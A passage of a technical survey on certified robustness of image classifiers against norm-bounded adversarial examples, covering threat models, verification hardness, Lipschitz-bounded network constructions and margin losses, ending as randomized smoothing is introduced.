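# Lipschitz-bounded networks and randomized smoothing: certified protection against norm-bounded adversarial examples

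## Adversarial examples, norm balls and what a certificate guarantees

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In the standard case, an attacker changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small to see, and an image classifier (a model that sorts pictures into fixed classes) puts the photograph in the wrong class. The evidence for most defences comes from testing, in which the designer attacks the model and counts how often the attacks fail. Two families of methods offer a mathematical proof instead. Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant are built to limit how much the output can change for a given change in the input. Randomized smoothing classifies by majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. Either can prove, for a particular input, that no alteration within a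 stated distance changes the answer.

The subject began as a security question. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented at a 2013 conference) treated the attack as an optimisation problem. Its classifiers compute a score and label an input malicious when the score is above zero. The attacker starts from a malicious sample and changes it step by step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, staying within a maximum distance of the original. The main test was a detector of malware in PDF files that counts how often certain keywords occur. Removing a keyword tends to corrupt the file, so the attacker could only add them. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear detector, which adds up weighted counts. An attacker who didn't know the detector's internals did nearly as well by training a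 stand-in on 100 samples labelled with the real detector's answers.

Soon afterwards, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". For a given image and a wrong target class, they searched for the smallest change that makes the network output that class. They succeeded on every sample they tried, for every network they studied, with changes that are hard to see. On handwritten digits, tailored changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 1, which made the digits hardly readable, still left about half of them correctly classified. Testing only with random noise would therefore reveal very little about the worst case. The changes also carried over between models.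 When the researchers enlarged them to about 0.1 per pixel, examples built against a network trained on one half of the data fooled a similar network trained on the other half 43% of the time, against 2.7% for random noise of that size.

Szegedy and colleagues also offered a partial diagnosis, which led to the development of Lipschitz-bounded networks. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Because a network is a chain of layers, its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. For AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, they calculated upper bounds between 2.75 and 11 for each of eight layers. The product of these bounds, leaving aside the network's normalisation steps, is roughly 790,000. With a bound that large, a tiny change in the input could produce an enormous change in the output.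 Szegedy and colleagues noted that large bounds do not imply that adversarial examples exist, but small enough bounds rule them out. They suggested penalising the bounds during training.

### Measuring a change

A proof about small changes to an input must specify how to measure their size. Suppose we darken every pixel by 0.1 in a four-pixel image with brightness values 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.7. The l-infinity norm of this change is the largest change to any single pixel, which is 0.1. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and darkened images, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is 0.2. If we instead darken only the first pixel, by 0.2, the l2 norm is still 0.2, but the l-infinity norm doubles to 0.2.

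The disagreement grows with the number of pixels. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing each of them by one brightness level out of 255 moves the image about 0.004 in l-infinity and about 1.5 in l2. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that an l2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each. Interpreting a distance therefore requires knowing the norm and the size of the image.

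A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of a given input. For an image of two pixels, the l2 ball is a disc and the l-infinity ball is a square. The ball is one part of a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Research on certificates has mostly settled on one threat model, in which the attacker wants any wrong answer, has full knowledge of the model, and may move the input anywhere inside the ball. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), defines this threat model formally. Assuming full knowledge is sensible because a proof that holds against a fully informed attacker also holds against less informed ones. However, the threat model allows only a narrow set of changes. Biggio and colleagues had argued that the distance should reflect the attacker's effort and that the right measure depends on the application. For a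 spam filter, it might be the number of words a spammer can alter before the message loses its meaning. The l2 and l-infinity balls are mathematically convenient, and for images they roughly match what people notice.

### Why researchers wanted proofs

Empirical robustness, meaning accuracy under the attacks that someone has tried, has been a poor guide to accuracy under the next attack. In the PDF experiments, neural networks at first looked much harder to evade than linear detectors, because their scores were nearly flat over large regions and gave the attack no slope to follow. Adding a term that steered the attack towards typical harmless files let it make progress again. Some later defences produced a similar effect, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that this gave little protection. They circumvented seven of the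 nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces their results: six of those defences kept between 0% and 9% accuracy, and the seventh, tested on handwritten digits, kept 55%. (Some of the six had proposed adding adversarial training, and the figures are for the defence without it.) Adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly, has been the most successful empirical defence, but it offers no proof either. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, it tries to minimise the worst loss inside a ball around each training input, but the search for that worst case is only approximate, so it actually minimises an underestimate. A failed attack on the finished model doesn't rule out that a different attack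 would succeed.

### Complete and incomplete verification

The obvious remedy is to check a trained network over the whole ball. For each rival class, a verifier searches the ball for the correct class's smallest lead over that rival. If the smallest lead is positive for every rival, the ball contains no adversarial example. A complete verifier solves this problem exactly, so if it fails to prove robustness, an adversarial example exists.

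Exact answers are expensive. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function and the problem is easy, but n units can have up to 2^n combinations of states. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that deciding whether some input satisfies a given property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, consists of clauses with three statements each, and the task is to choose true (1) or false (0) for the variables so that every clause contains at least one true statement. For each clause, a small piece of network computes

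$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)),$$

which is 1 if any of the three statements is true and 0 if none is. Another piece adds up these outputs. With n clauses the sum can reach n exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a tool that could always say quickly whether the network's output can reach n would solve every such puzzle quickly. (The full proof includes a further device that keeps the inputs close to 0 or 1.) Strictly speaking, NP-completeness belongs to the search for a violation. The complementary question, whether a property holds for every input, is the one a certificate answers, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* classes it as coNP-complete (*Iterated Narrow Networks*, 2026), the mirror image of NP-complete.

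Although verification is hard in the worst case, a verifier can still perform reasonably well on particular networks. Katz and colleagues tested their complete verifier on networks with 300 ReLU units, built as prototypes for a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and found that it could ignore many of the units. For one input, it found adversarial examples at an l-infinity distance of 0.05 and proved in about ten minutes that none existed within 0.025. For another, a proof at distance 0.01 took 6 seconds and one at 0.1 took about four hours. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) proved, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that the worst-case hardness persists when a little random noise is added to the weights, so it does not depend on exact weight values. The theorem does not show that typical trained networks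 are hard to verify.

In practice, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), a complete verifier has to use a case-splitting search that takes exponential time in the worst case. Tools have improved greatly since 2017, and the field's annual competition now includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But its organisers, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, still call neural network verification an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). The competition's vision transformers (image models with an architecture like that of language models) better indicate the difficulty. Their designers limited them to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters to make verification tractable, and they classify only around 60% of unaltered images correctly.

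The alternative is a sound but incomplete method, which never certifies a ball that contains a change of answer but may decline to certify a safe one. It is faster because it computes only a guaranteed lower bound on the smallest lead. Suppose a toy classifier labels the four-pixel image "bright" if its values add up to more than 2. They add up to 2.8, so an attacker must remove 0.8 in total. The smallest l2 change that does this takes 0.2 from each pixel and has norm 0.4, so the exact radius is 0.4. A cruder method that overestimated fourfold how fast the sum can fall would certify a radius of 0.1, which is valid but weaker than the exact result. Li and colleagues report that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the exact radius on every network.

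Both Lipschitz-bounded networks and randomized smoothing are incomplete methods. The first derives its bound from known limits on how much each layer can stretch distances, and the second from how large the majority is when the classifier votes on noisy copies of the input. Neither contradicts the hardness results, which apply to arbitrary ReLU networks. Both methods instead build a classifier for which a useful bound can be computed efficiently, and prove their guarantees for that classifier.

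### What a certificate states

A certificate is a proof, computed for one input x, that the model's answer is the same everywhere within a stated distance. In symbols, for a classifier f and a certified radius r,

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| < r.$$

For a Lipschitz-bounded network, the statement holds with certainty if the computation is correct. For randomized smoothing, f is the voting classifier, not the ordinary model it is built from, and the statement has a small chance of being wrong. The user chooses that chance in advance, and Cohen and colleagues mostly used 0.1%.

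The formula does not use the true class of x, so a certificate shows that the model's answer is stable without showing that it is correct. Brau and colleagues note that if the model is confidently wrong at x, a certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. An attacker may also have altered the input before it is certified. For example, darkening each pixel of the four-pixel image by 0.45, which takes it well outside the certified ball, lowers the sum to 1.0. The toy classifier then labels the image "dark" with a certified l2 radius of 0.5, larger than the original's 0.4. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a certificate as a bound on the distance to the nearest input that changes the class, which need not be the nearest adversarial example. Researchers disagree about how much this matters for security.

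Benchmarks use the test set's labels to check correctness as well as stability. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share that it classifies correctly with a certificate of radius r or more. For example, a model might classify 80 of 100 test images correctly, with certificates at the chosen radius for 60 of those 80 and for 5 of the 20 it gets wrong. Its clean accuracy is 80% and its certified accuracy is 60%, because the 5 certified mistakes are excluded. Excluding them requires labels, which are not available in deployment, so the certificates alone cannot be used to tell which of the 65 certified predictions are wrong.

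The true share of inputs that are both correct and stable lies between certified accuracy, which leaves out safe inputs that an incomplete method can't certify, and empirical robustness, which includes unsafe inputs for which the attack found no adversarial example. For smoothing, this holds up to the small chance of error. A large gap between the two figures can mean a loose proof or a weak attack. Certified accuracy should also be reported with clean accuracy, because a classifier that gives the same answer to every input is stable at any radius. On a test set with ten equally common classes, its certified accuracy is 10% however large the ball.

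## Proof by architecture: networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores, which an attacker must close to change the answer. If the scores can change only slowly as the input changes, the attacker has to move the input at least a certain distance to close the gap, and that distance is a certified radius. This approach requires building networks whose scores provably change slowly and training them so that the margins are still wide.

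### From margin to radius

Write F(x) for the vector of scores at input x. It has Lipschitz constant L in the l2 norm if

$$\|F(x') - F(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|x' - x\|_2 \quad \text{for all inputs } x \text{ and } x'.$$

An attacker who moves the input by a distance r therefore moves the score vector by at most Lr. The most efficient way to use that movement is to lower the winning score and raise the runner-up's score by the same amount, a. This moves the score vector by a√2 and closes the gap by 2a. Since a√2 can't exceed Lr, the gap shrinks by at most √2·Lr, and the answer can't change until that amount reaches the margin M(x). The certified radius is therefore

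$$r(x) = \frac{M(x)}{L\sqrt{2}}.$$

The same radius holds for every other class, because their scores are at least as far below the top score as the runner-up's. With L = 1 and a margin of 0.60, the radius is 0.60/1.414 = 0.424, or about 108/255, one of the distances at which researchers usually report results.

The factor √2 is specific to the l2 norm. In l-infinity, both scores can change by the full Lr at once, so the divisor is 2L. Brau and colleagues give a single formula that covers every such norm. For each norm, the certificate uses only the scores the network already computes, so certifying an input takes no more computation than classifying it.

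Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, applied the same reasoning to networks that label every pixel of an image. Each pixel has its own radius, but the attacker has one budget for the whole image. To change several labels, the attacker needs a budget whose square is at least the sum of those pixels' squared radii. If three pixels have radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, an attacker with a budget of 0.32 might change any one label but not all three, because 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.14 is more than 0.32², which is about 0.10. Adding the squared radii, smallest first, until the sum would exceed the squared budget gives an upper limit on how many labels can change. Massena and colleagues found this about 600 times faster than randomized smoothing with comparable certificates.

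### Why ordinary networks get useless certificates

Nearly every standard network has a finite Lipschitz constant (attention layers, the core of language models, are the main exception), but the constant is usually too large to certify a useful radius. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, and its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. As with AlexNet, multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound for the whole network, so ten layers with a norm of 2 give a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A margin of 0.60 then certifies a radius of about 0.0004, roughly a tenth of one brightness level in one pixel.

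Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants usually overestimates the constant of the whole network. *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (Prach and Lampert, 2022) explains that each layer's constant describes only the direction it stretches most, and those directions rarely line up from one layer to the next. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has norm 2, so the product bound is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

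Better bounds exist, but they take more computation. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) instead estimates an upper bound, using the fact that the slope of an activation function such as ReLU stays between known limits. This turns the search for a bound into a semidefinite programme, a type of optimisation problem that a solver can solve to its true optimum. The computation grows with the cube of the number of activation units, according to *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025), so doubling the units multiplies the work by about eight.

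Even with a perfect estimate of its Lipschitz constant, an ordinary network would get only a small certified radius, because the constant itself is usually large. Brau and colleagues compared two classifiers on the same image from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour pictures in ten classes. The first, a standard 56-layer network called ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2 on the image, but that margin disappeared within a distance of about 0.07, which implies a Lipschitz constant of at least 100 or so. The second was 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its constant is at most 1. Its margin must have been only about 0.34, but its certified radius was about 0.24, more than three times the distance at which the ResNet's answer changed. A large margin therefore isn't evidence of robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is also known.

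Dividing a trained network's scores by its Lipschitz bound makes the network 1-Lipschitz, but it also shrinks the margins by the same factor, leaving the certified radii unchanged. The constraint has to be present during training so that the optimiser can find weights that both satisfy it and fit the data. Most designs make every layer 1-Lipschitz, which makes the whole network 1-Lipschitz at any depth.

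Orthogonal weight matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I, preserve the length of every vector. A matrix that merely has norm 1 may preserve length in one direction and shrink all the others. After many such layers, the signal fades, and so does the gradient that training sends back through the network. Orthogonal layers avoid this and also make the product bound close to exact. Researchers have imposed orthogonality through the training loss, the formula for the weights, and the optimiser.

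### A penalty in the training loss

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty to the loss for each weight matrix:

$$R(W) = \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2,$$

where the norm is the root of the sum of the squared entries and β sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is zero exactly when W is orthogonal. Brau and colleagues show that one gradient step on it, with a suitable step size, changes each stretching factor s of the matrix to 1.5s − 0.5s³. Starting from 0.5, repeated steps give 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999, so convergence is fast once the factor is near 1.

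During training, though, the classification loss keeps moving the weights away from orthogonality, and there is time for only a few penalty steps after each update. The matrices end up nearly orthogonal, with no strict limit on the deviation. The penalty makes the network less sensitive, but a certificate still requires a bound on the trained network's Lipschitz constant.

### A formula for the weights

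In the second approach, the parameters θ can take any values, and a formula converts them into weights that always give a 1-Lipschitz layer, so training needs no special handling. For ordinary linear layers, the weights can be computed once and stored, so the finished network runs as fast as any other. Most research on Lipschitz-bounded networks has gone into finding better formulas. The table lists six, with the result of each for the matrix θ that has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1).

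| Construction | Formula | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | $W = \theta / \lVert\theta\rVert_2$ | Stretches by factors of 1 and 0.38 |
| AOL (almost-orthogonal Lipschitz) | $W = \theta D$, with $D_{ii} = \big(\sum_j \lvert\theta^\top\theta\rvert_{ij}\big)^{-1/2}$ | Stretches by factors of 1 and 0.41 |
| Cayley transform | $W = (I - A)(I + A)^{-1}$, with $A = \theta - \theta^\top$ | Rotation by 90 degrees |
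| Skew exponential | $W = I + A + \tfrac{1}{2}A^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}A^3 + \dots$, with the same $A$ | Rotation by 57 degrees |
| Block reflector | $W = I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$ | Reflection, with $V$ the second column of θ |
| SLL (semidefinite-programming-based Lipschitz layer) | $h(x) = x - 2\theta T^{-1}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta^\top x + b)$ | Non-linear layer that never stretches |

AOL is easy to check by hand. For the example, θᵀθ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), which sum to 2 and 3, so the recipe divides the first column of θ by √2 and the second by √3. To see why that is enough, apply θ to a vector (v₁, v₂). The squared length of the result is

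$$(v_1 + v_2)^2 + v_2^2 = v_1^2 + 2v_1v_2 + 2v_2^2 \le 2v_1^2 + 3v_2^2,$$

because 2v₁v₂ is never more than v₁² + v₂². Dividing the columns by √2 and √3 cancels the 2 and the 3, which leaves v₁² + v₂², the squared length of the input. The new matrix has rows (0.707, 0.577) and (0, 0.577), and it can't lengthen any vector. It preserves the length of (√2, √3) exactly: the output is (2, 1), and both have length √5. Prach and Lampert's general proof is the same inequality applied to every pair of columns.

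AOL doesn't guarantee an orthogonal matrix. The one in this example is far from orthogonal, since it shrinks vectors in another direction to 0.41 of their length. Prach and Lampert found that training mostly corrects this. AOL rescales overlapping columns more heavily, which narrows the range of the scores and raises the loss, so the optimiser tends to arrive at nearly orthogonal matrices.

Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, showed that several of these constructions come from one condition. Find positive numbers Tᵢ such that

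$$\|\theta v\|^2 \le \sum_i T_i v_i^2 \quad \text{for every vector } v.$$

Dividing each column of θ by the square root of its Tᵢ then gives a 1-Lipschitz layer. Setting every Tᵢ to the squared spectral norm of θ gives spectral normalization, and setting the Tᵢ to the row sums of |θᵀθ| gives AOL. If θ is orthogonal, every Tᵢ can be 1.

The same numbers also give a residual layer, which adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. This is the SLL formula in the table, with T the diagonal matrix of the Tᵢ. Take two inputs that differ by u, and let d be the resulting difference between the ReLU outputs. The squared distance between the layer's two outputs is

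$$\|u - 2\theta T^{-1}d\|^2 \le \|u\|^2 - 4\sum_i \frac{(\theta^\top u)_i\, d_i}{T_i} + 4\sum_i \frac{d_i^2}{T_i} \le \|u\|^2.$$

The first step uses the condition on T. The second uses the inequality dᵢ² ≤ (θᵀu)ᵢdᵢ, which holds because ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1. SLL also multiplies the entries of each row sum by ratios of trainable positive numbers, qⱼ/qᵢ, which lets training find a tighter T. The earlier convex potential layer is the special case in which every Tᵢ is the squared spectral norm.

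The Cayley transform, the skew exponential and the block reflector all produce exactly orthogonal matrices. The first two start from a skew-symmetric matrix, one that changes sign when its rows and columns are swapped. For example, if A has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the Cayley transform turns it into the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which is a quarter turn. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) also gives a version for rectangular matrices.

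In practice, a program has to cut the exponential's infinite sum short. In the example, keeping only I + A + A²/2 gives a matrix that stretches every vector by 12%, so the layer is no longer 1-Lipschitz. Adding terms fixes this but takes more computation. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem in LOT, which uses Newton's iteration to compute a matrix square root. With some starting weights, the result was not orthogonal at all, even in 64-bit arithmetic.

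Their own block reflector needs no iteration. It flips the directions spanned by the columns of V and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. V can have far fewer columns than rows, which keeps the matrix to invert small and saves time and memory. Because a block reflector can only flip directions or leave them unchanged, a single layer can't represent most rotations, and if V is square the result is −I. Lai and colleagues rely on depth to make up for this, and their experiments suggest that it does.

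Image classifiers mostly use convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights (the kernel) across the picture. When neighbouring positions overlap, making the kernel orthogonal doesn't make the whole convolution orthogonal. *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (Trockman and Kolter, 2021) solves this problem with the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. If the picture wraps around at its edges, a convolution acts on each frequency separately, as an ordinary matrix that mixes the channels (the separate feature maps that a layer computes). Applying the Cayley transform to each of these matrices makes the whole convolution orthogonal, and the block reflector works the same way.

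The network then has to compute a Fourier transform and its inverse in every layer, even after training. The skew exponential needs no Fourier transform, but it takes 6 to 12 convolutions per layer, according to Araujo and colleagues. AOL needs less computation because it only rescales the input channels by factors that depend on the kernel and not on the image size.

### Optimising along the orthogonal matrices

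The third approach stores orthogonal matrices directly and changes the optimiser so that every update produces another orthogonal matrix. The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface inside the space of all matrices. For 2 by 2 rotations, this surface is a circle, with one point for each angle. An ordinary gradient step moves in a straight line and leaves the circle, so the modified optimiser turns the matrix by a small angle instead.

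In larger dimensions the optimiser first removes the part of the gradient that points off the surface. Call what remains g. It then updates the weights by

$$W_{\text{new}} = W \exp(-\alpha\, W^\top g),$$

where α is the step size. The matrix Wᵀg is skew-symmetric, so its exponential is a rotation, and a rotation of an orthogonal matrix is again orthogonal.

Computing a matrix exponential at every step would be too slow for a large network. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) pointed out in *LipNeXt* that large networks train with small steps, typically around 0.001, and that a few terms are enough to approximate the exponential of a small matrix. In the earlier example, the truncated sum stretched vectors by 12%, but if the entries of A are 0.01 instead of 1, it is wrong by only about one part in a billion. Their optimiser uses two to four terms after the identity, depending on the size of the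 update, and computes the full exponential only for large updates.

The tiny errors still accumulate, so the optimiser replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the training data. Averaging the current weights with those from some steps earlier is a common way to stabilise training, but the average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal (the average of I and −I is zero). The optimiser instead goes back to the earlier matrix and applies half of the accumulated rotation.

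According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has found a comparable update for convolution kernels, so LipNeXt has no convolutions. To move information between neighbouring positions, it shifts one sixteenth of the channels one pixel to the left, and equal shares to the right, up and down. The other three quarters are not shifted. Shifting with wrap-around only rearranges numbers, so it preserves every distance. Hu and colleagues support the choice with a theorem that, for a single channel, shifts (with or without a change of sign) are the only convolutions that preserve all lengths. This is true for kernels that are small compared with the image, such as 3 by 3, but they state it too generally. On a ring of four pixels, the kernel (½, ½, ½, −½) also preserves every length. This error doesn't affect the certificates, which only require that shifts preserve distances.

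A full LipNeXt block computes

$$Z = \sigma\big(M R^\top S(R(X + p)) + b\big).$$

Here X is the block's input and p is a learned pattern that marks positions. The orthogonal matrix R mixes the channels, S shifts some of them, Rᵀ undoes the mixing, and a second orthogonal matrix M mixes the channels again. Without R, S would shift the same channels in every block. Adding p or b doesn't change the distance between two inputs, and every other step is 1-Lipschitz.

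The network relies mainly on the shift to combine information across positions in the image, and without it, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel also did worse than shifting a quarter of them, perhaps because the network then loses information about position. The activation σ, which Hu and colleagues call β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fixed share of the channels (by default three quarters) and leaves the rest unchanged. At the end, the network summarises each channel by its l2 norm over the whole image, which is also a 1-Lipschitz operation.

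The block consists of matrix multiplications and shifts, so it runs in the low-precision arithmetic that current hardware handles fastest, and Hu and colleagues trained versions with one and two billion parameters. The Fourier-based layers need complex numbers, which the main software frameworks support poorly at low precision.

### Activations and what the networks can represent

ReLU satisfies the Lipschitz constraint, but its slope is zero for negative inputs, so part of the gradient is lost there. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot compensate with larger weights, as an ordinary network can, so its scores change more slowly than the bound permits and its margins are small.

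The absolute value function is a simple example of this loss. A ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer maps x to (x, −x) and the last layer adds two numbers, so each has norm √2. Scaling both layers down to norm 1 gives |x|/2, which has half the slope that the constraint allows.

*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proposed an activation called GroupSort, which divides the values in a layer into groups and sorts each group. Sorting rearranges values without changing any of them, so GroupSort preserves the length of the gradient. With groups of two, it returns the larger value and then the smaller, a version known as MaxMin or MinMax. With MaxMin, the network in the example can compute |x| using two layers of norm 1. The first layer sends x to (x, −x)/√2, MaxMin turns this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the last layer subtracts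 the second value from the first and divides by √2 to give |x|.

LipNeXt's activation, β-Abs, is closely related to MinMax. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their absolute difference, and the smaller is half their sum minus half their absolute difference. MinMax is therefore the same as rotating each pair of values by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of one coordinate and rotating back. A LipNeXt layer can learn these rotations, so β-Abs can represent anything that MinMax can when it takes the absolute value of half the channels.

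In principle, a Lipschitz bound does not rule out any two-class classifier. For any division of the inputs into two classes, we can score each input by its distance from the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving the input by r changes this score by at most r, so the score is 1-Lipschitz. It reproduces the boundary exactly, and its absolute value is the largest radius that can be certified at that input. This does not show whether a particular architecture can come close to such a function.

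The main tool for answering this question is a restricted version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem from Anil and colleagues. It applies to a family of 1-Lipschitz functions that meets two conditions. First, the family contains the maximum and the minimum of any two of its members. Second, for any two inputs and any two values that differ by no more than the distance between the inputs, the family contains a function that takes those values at those inputs. Such a family can approximate every scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded, closed region as closely as desired. GroupSort networks meet these conditions, since sorting supplies the maximum and minimum. However, Brau and colleagues point out that the result uses constraints suited to the l-infinity norm and does not immediately carry over to the l2 norm, which most certificates use.

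For some years this made ReLU look like the wrong choice. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, proved that residual connections remove the handicap. Their layers have the form x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), where W has norm at most 1 and τ lies between 0 and 2. Take τ = 2, b = 0 and the single-row matrix W = (−1, 1)/√2. The layer then sends a pair (f, g) to

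$$\big(f + \mathrm{ReLU}(g - f),\; g - \mathrm{ReLU}(g - f)\big) = \big(\max(f, g),\; \min(f, g)\big).$$

For instance, (1, 3) becomes (3, 1). One residual ReLU layer can therefore compute MaxMin exactly, so the approximation theorem follows, now in the l2 norm. Convex potential layers and SLL are layers of the same kind, so the result also helps explain why they work with plain ReLU.

In the first version of the theorem, the network may be arbitrarily wide and its first linear map has no norm limit of its own, which is awkward in practice. A second version fixes the width and limits the norm of every layer. Both versions concern functions with a single output, while a classifier has one score per class. Murari and colleagues also state an extension to several outputs, although Brau and colleagues, a year later, still describe the general case as unknown. The theorems establish only that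 suitable weights exist, not how large the network must be or whether training will find them.

### Training for margin

A 1-Lipschitz network can have valid certificates whose radii are all close to zero. The radius depends on the margin, and training needs a loss function that encourages a large margin because the architecture does not ensure one.

To certify an input at radius ε, the network needs a margin of at least √2·Lε. The simplest loss measures the shortfall. This is the hinge loss,

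$$\max\big(0,\; \sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon - M(x, y)\big),$$

where M(x, y) is the lead of the correct class y over its strongest rival, negative if the network is wrong. With L = 1 and ε = 0.424 the target is 0.60, so a margin of 0.45 costs 0.15 and a margin of 0.70 costs nothing.

Most image classifiers train with cross-entropy, which converts the scores into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct class. Prach and Lampert modified it with an offset u and a temperature t:

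$$\ell(x, y) = t \cdot \mathrm{CrossEntropy}\!\left(y,\; \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{F(x) - u\,e_y}{t}\right)\right).$$

The vector e_y has a 1 in the position of the correct class and zeros elsewhere, so the formula subtracts u from the correct class's score before computing the loss. After this subtraction, the correct class has the highest score only if it led every other class by more than u. They used u = √2, which corresponds to a radius of 1, and t = ¼.

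With two classes, for example, this loss falls by 0.97 per unit of extra margin at a margin of 0.5, compared with 0.38 for ordinary cross-entropy. At a margin of 2.0, which is past the target, it falls by 0.09 per unit. The offset also sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. Raising it from √2/16 to √2, and t in proportion, reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.8% to 70.4% but increased certified accuracy at radius 1 from zero to 22.2%.

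GloRo, a method by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, adds an artificial class meaning "not certified", whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2·Lε. Suppose the scores are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1, with L = 1. For ε = 0.3, the artificial class scores 0.4 + 0.42 = 0.82, which is below the top score of 1.0, so the input is certified at that radius. For ε = 0.5, it scores 0.4 + 0.71 = 1.11, which is above the top score, so the input is not certified. Training with ordinary cross-entropy on the enlarged set of classes therefore favors predictions that are both correct and certified.

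GloRo estimates the network's Lipschitz constant L during training instead of forcing the layers to be 1-Lipschitz. It includes the estimate in the artificial score, so lowering the loss also tends to lower L. The guarantee depends on the estimate being no smaller than the true L.

EMMA, a later loss from the same line of work, adjusts the required lead for each rival class separately, depending on which class is the runner-up on the current image. If "dog" scores just below "cat" on a photograph of a cat and "lorry" scores far lower, EMMA requires the large radius against "dog" without pressing equally hard on every other class. Hu and colleagues used it to train LipNeXt.

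Whichever of these losses is used, a 1-Lipschitz network has limited margin to distribute among the images, so it matters which images get a wide one. The certified balls around two images with different labels can't overlap, so if the images are a distance of 1 apart, they can't both have a radius of 0.6. Lai and colleagues argue that limited capacity restricts margins further. They measure capacity by Rademacher complexity, which describes how well a family of functions can match random labels, and prove that a low value puts a lower bound on the average margin loss on the training data.

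An earlier method subtracted a multiple of the margin from the cross-entropy, which rewards extra margin without limit. Lai and colleagues found that this term's gradient jumps where the margin crosses zero and can dominate the rest of the loss. Their replacement, the logit annealing loss, gradually reduces the reward as the margin grows. Images whose margin is well above the target then have little influence on the weights, and training concentrates on the larger number still below it.

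## Proof by averaging: randomized smoothing

A Lipschitz-bounded network needs constraints on its layers. Randomized smoothing needs none, because its proof treats the network as a black box. The base classifier f can be any classifier, and the smoothed classifier g returns f's most common answer on noisy copies of the input x. In the ideal case of infinitely many copies,

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

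Here η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ (sigma), drawn independently for each pixel value, and g(x) is the class c that f returns with the highest probability.

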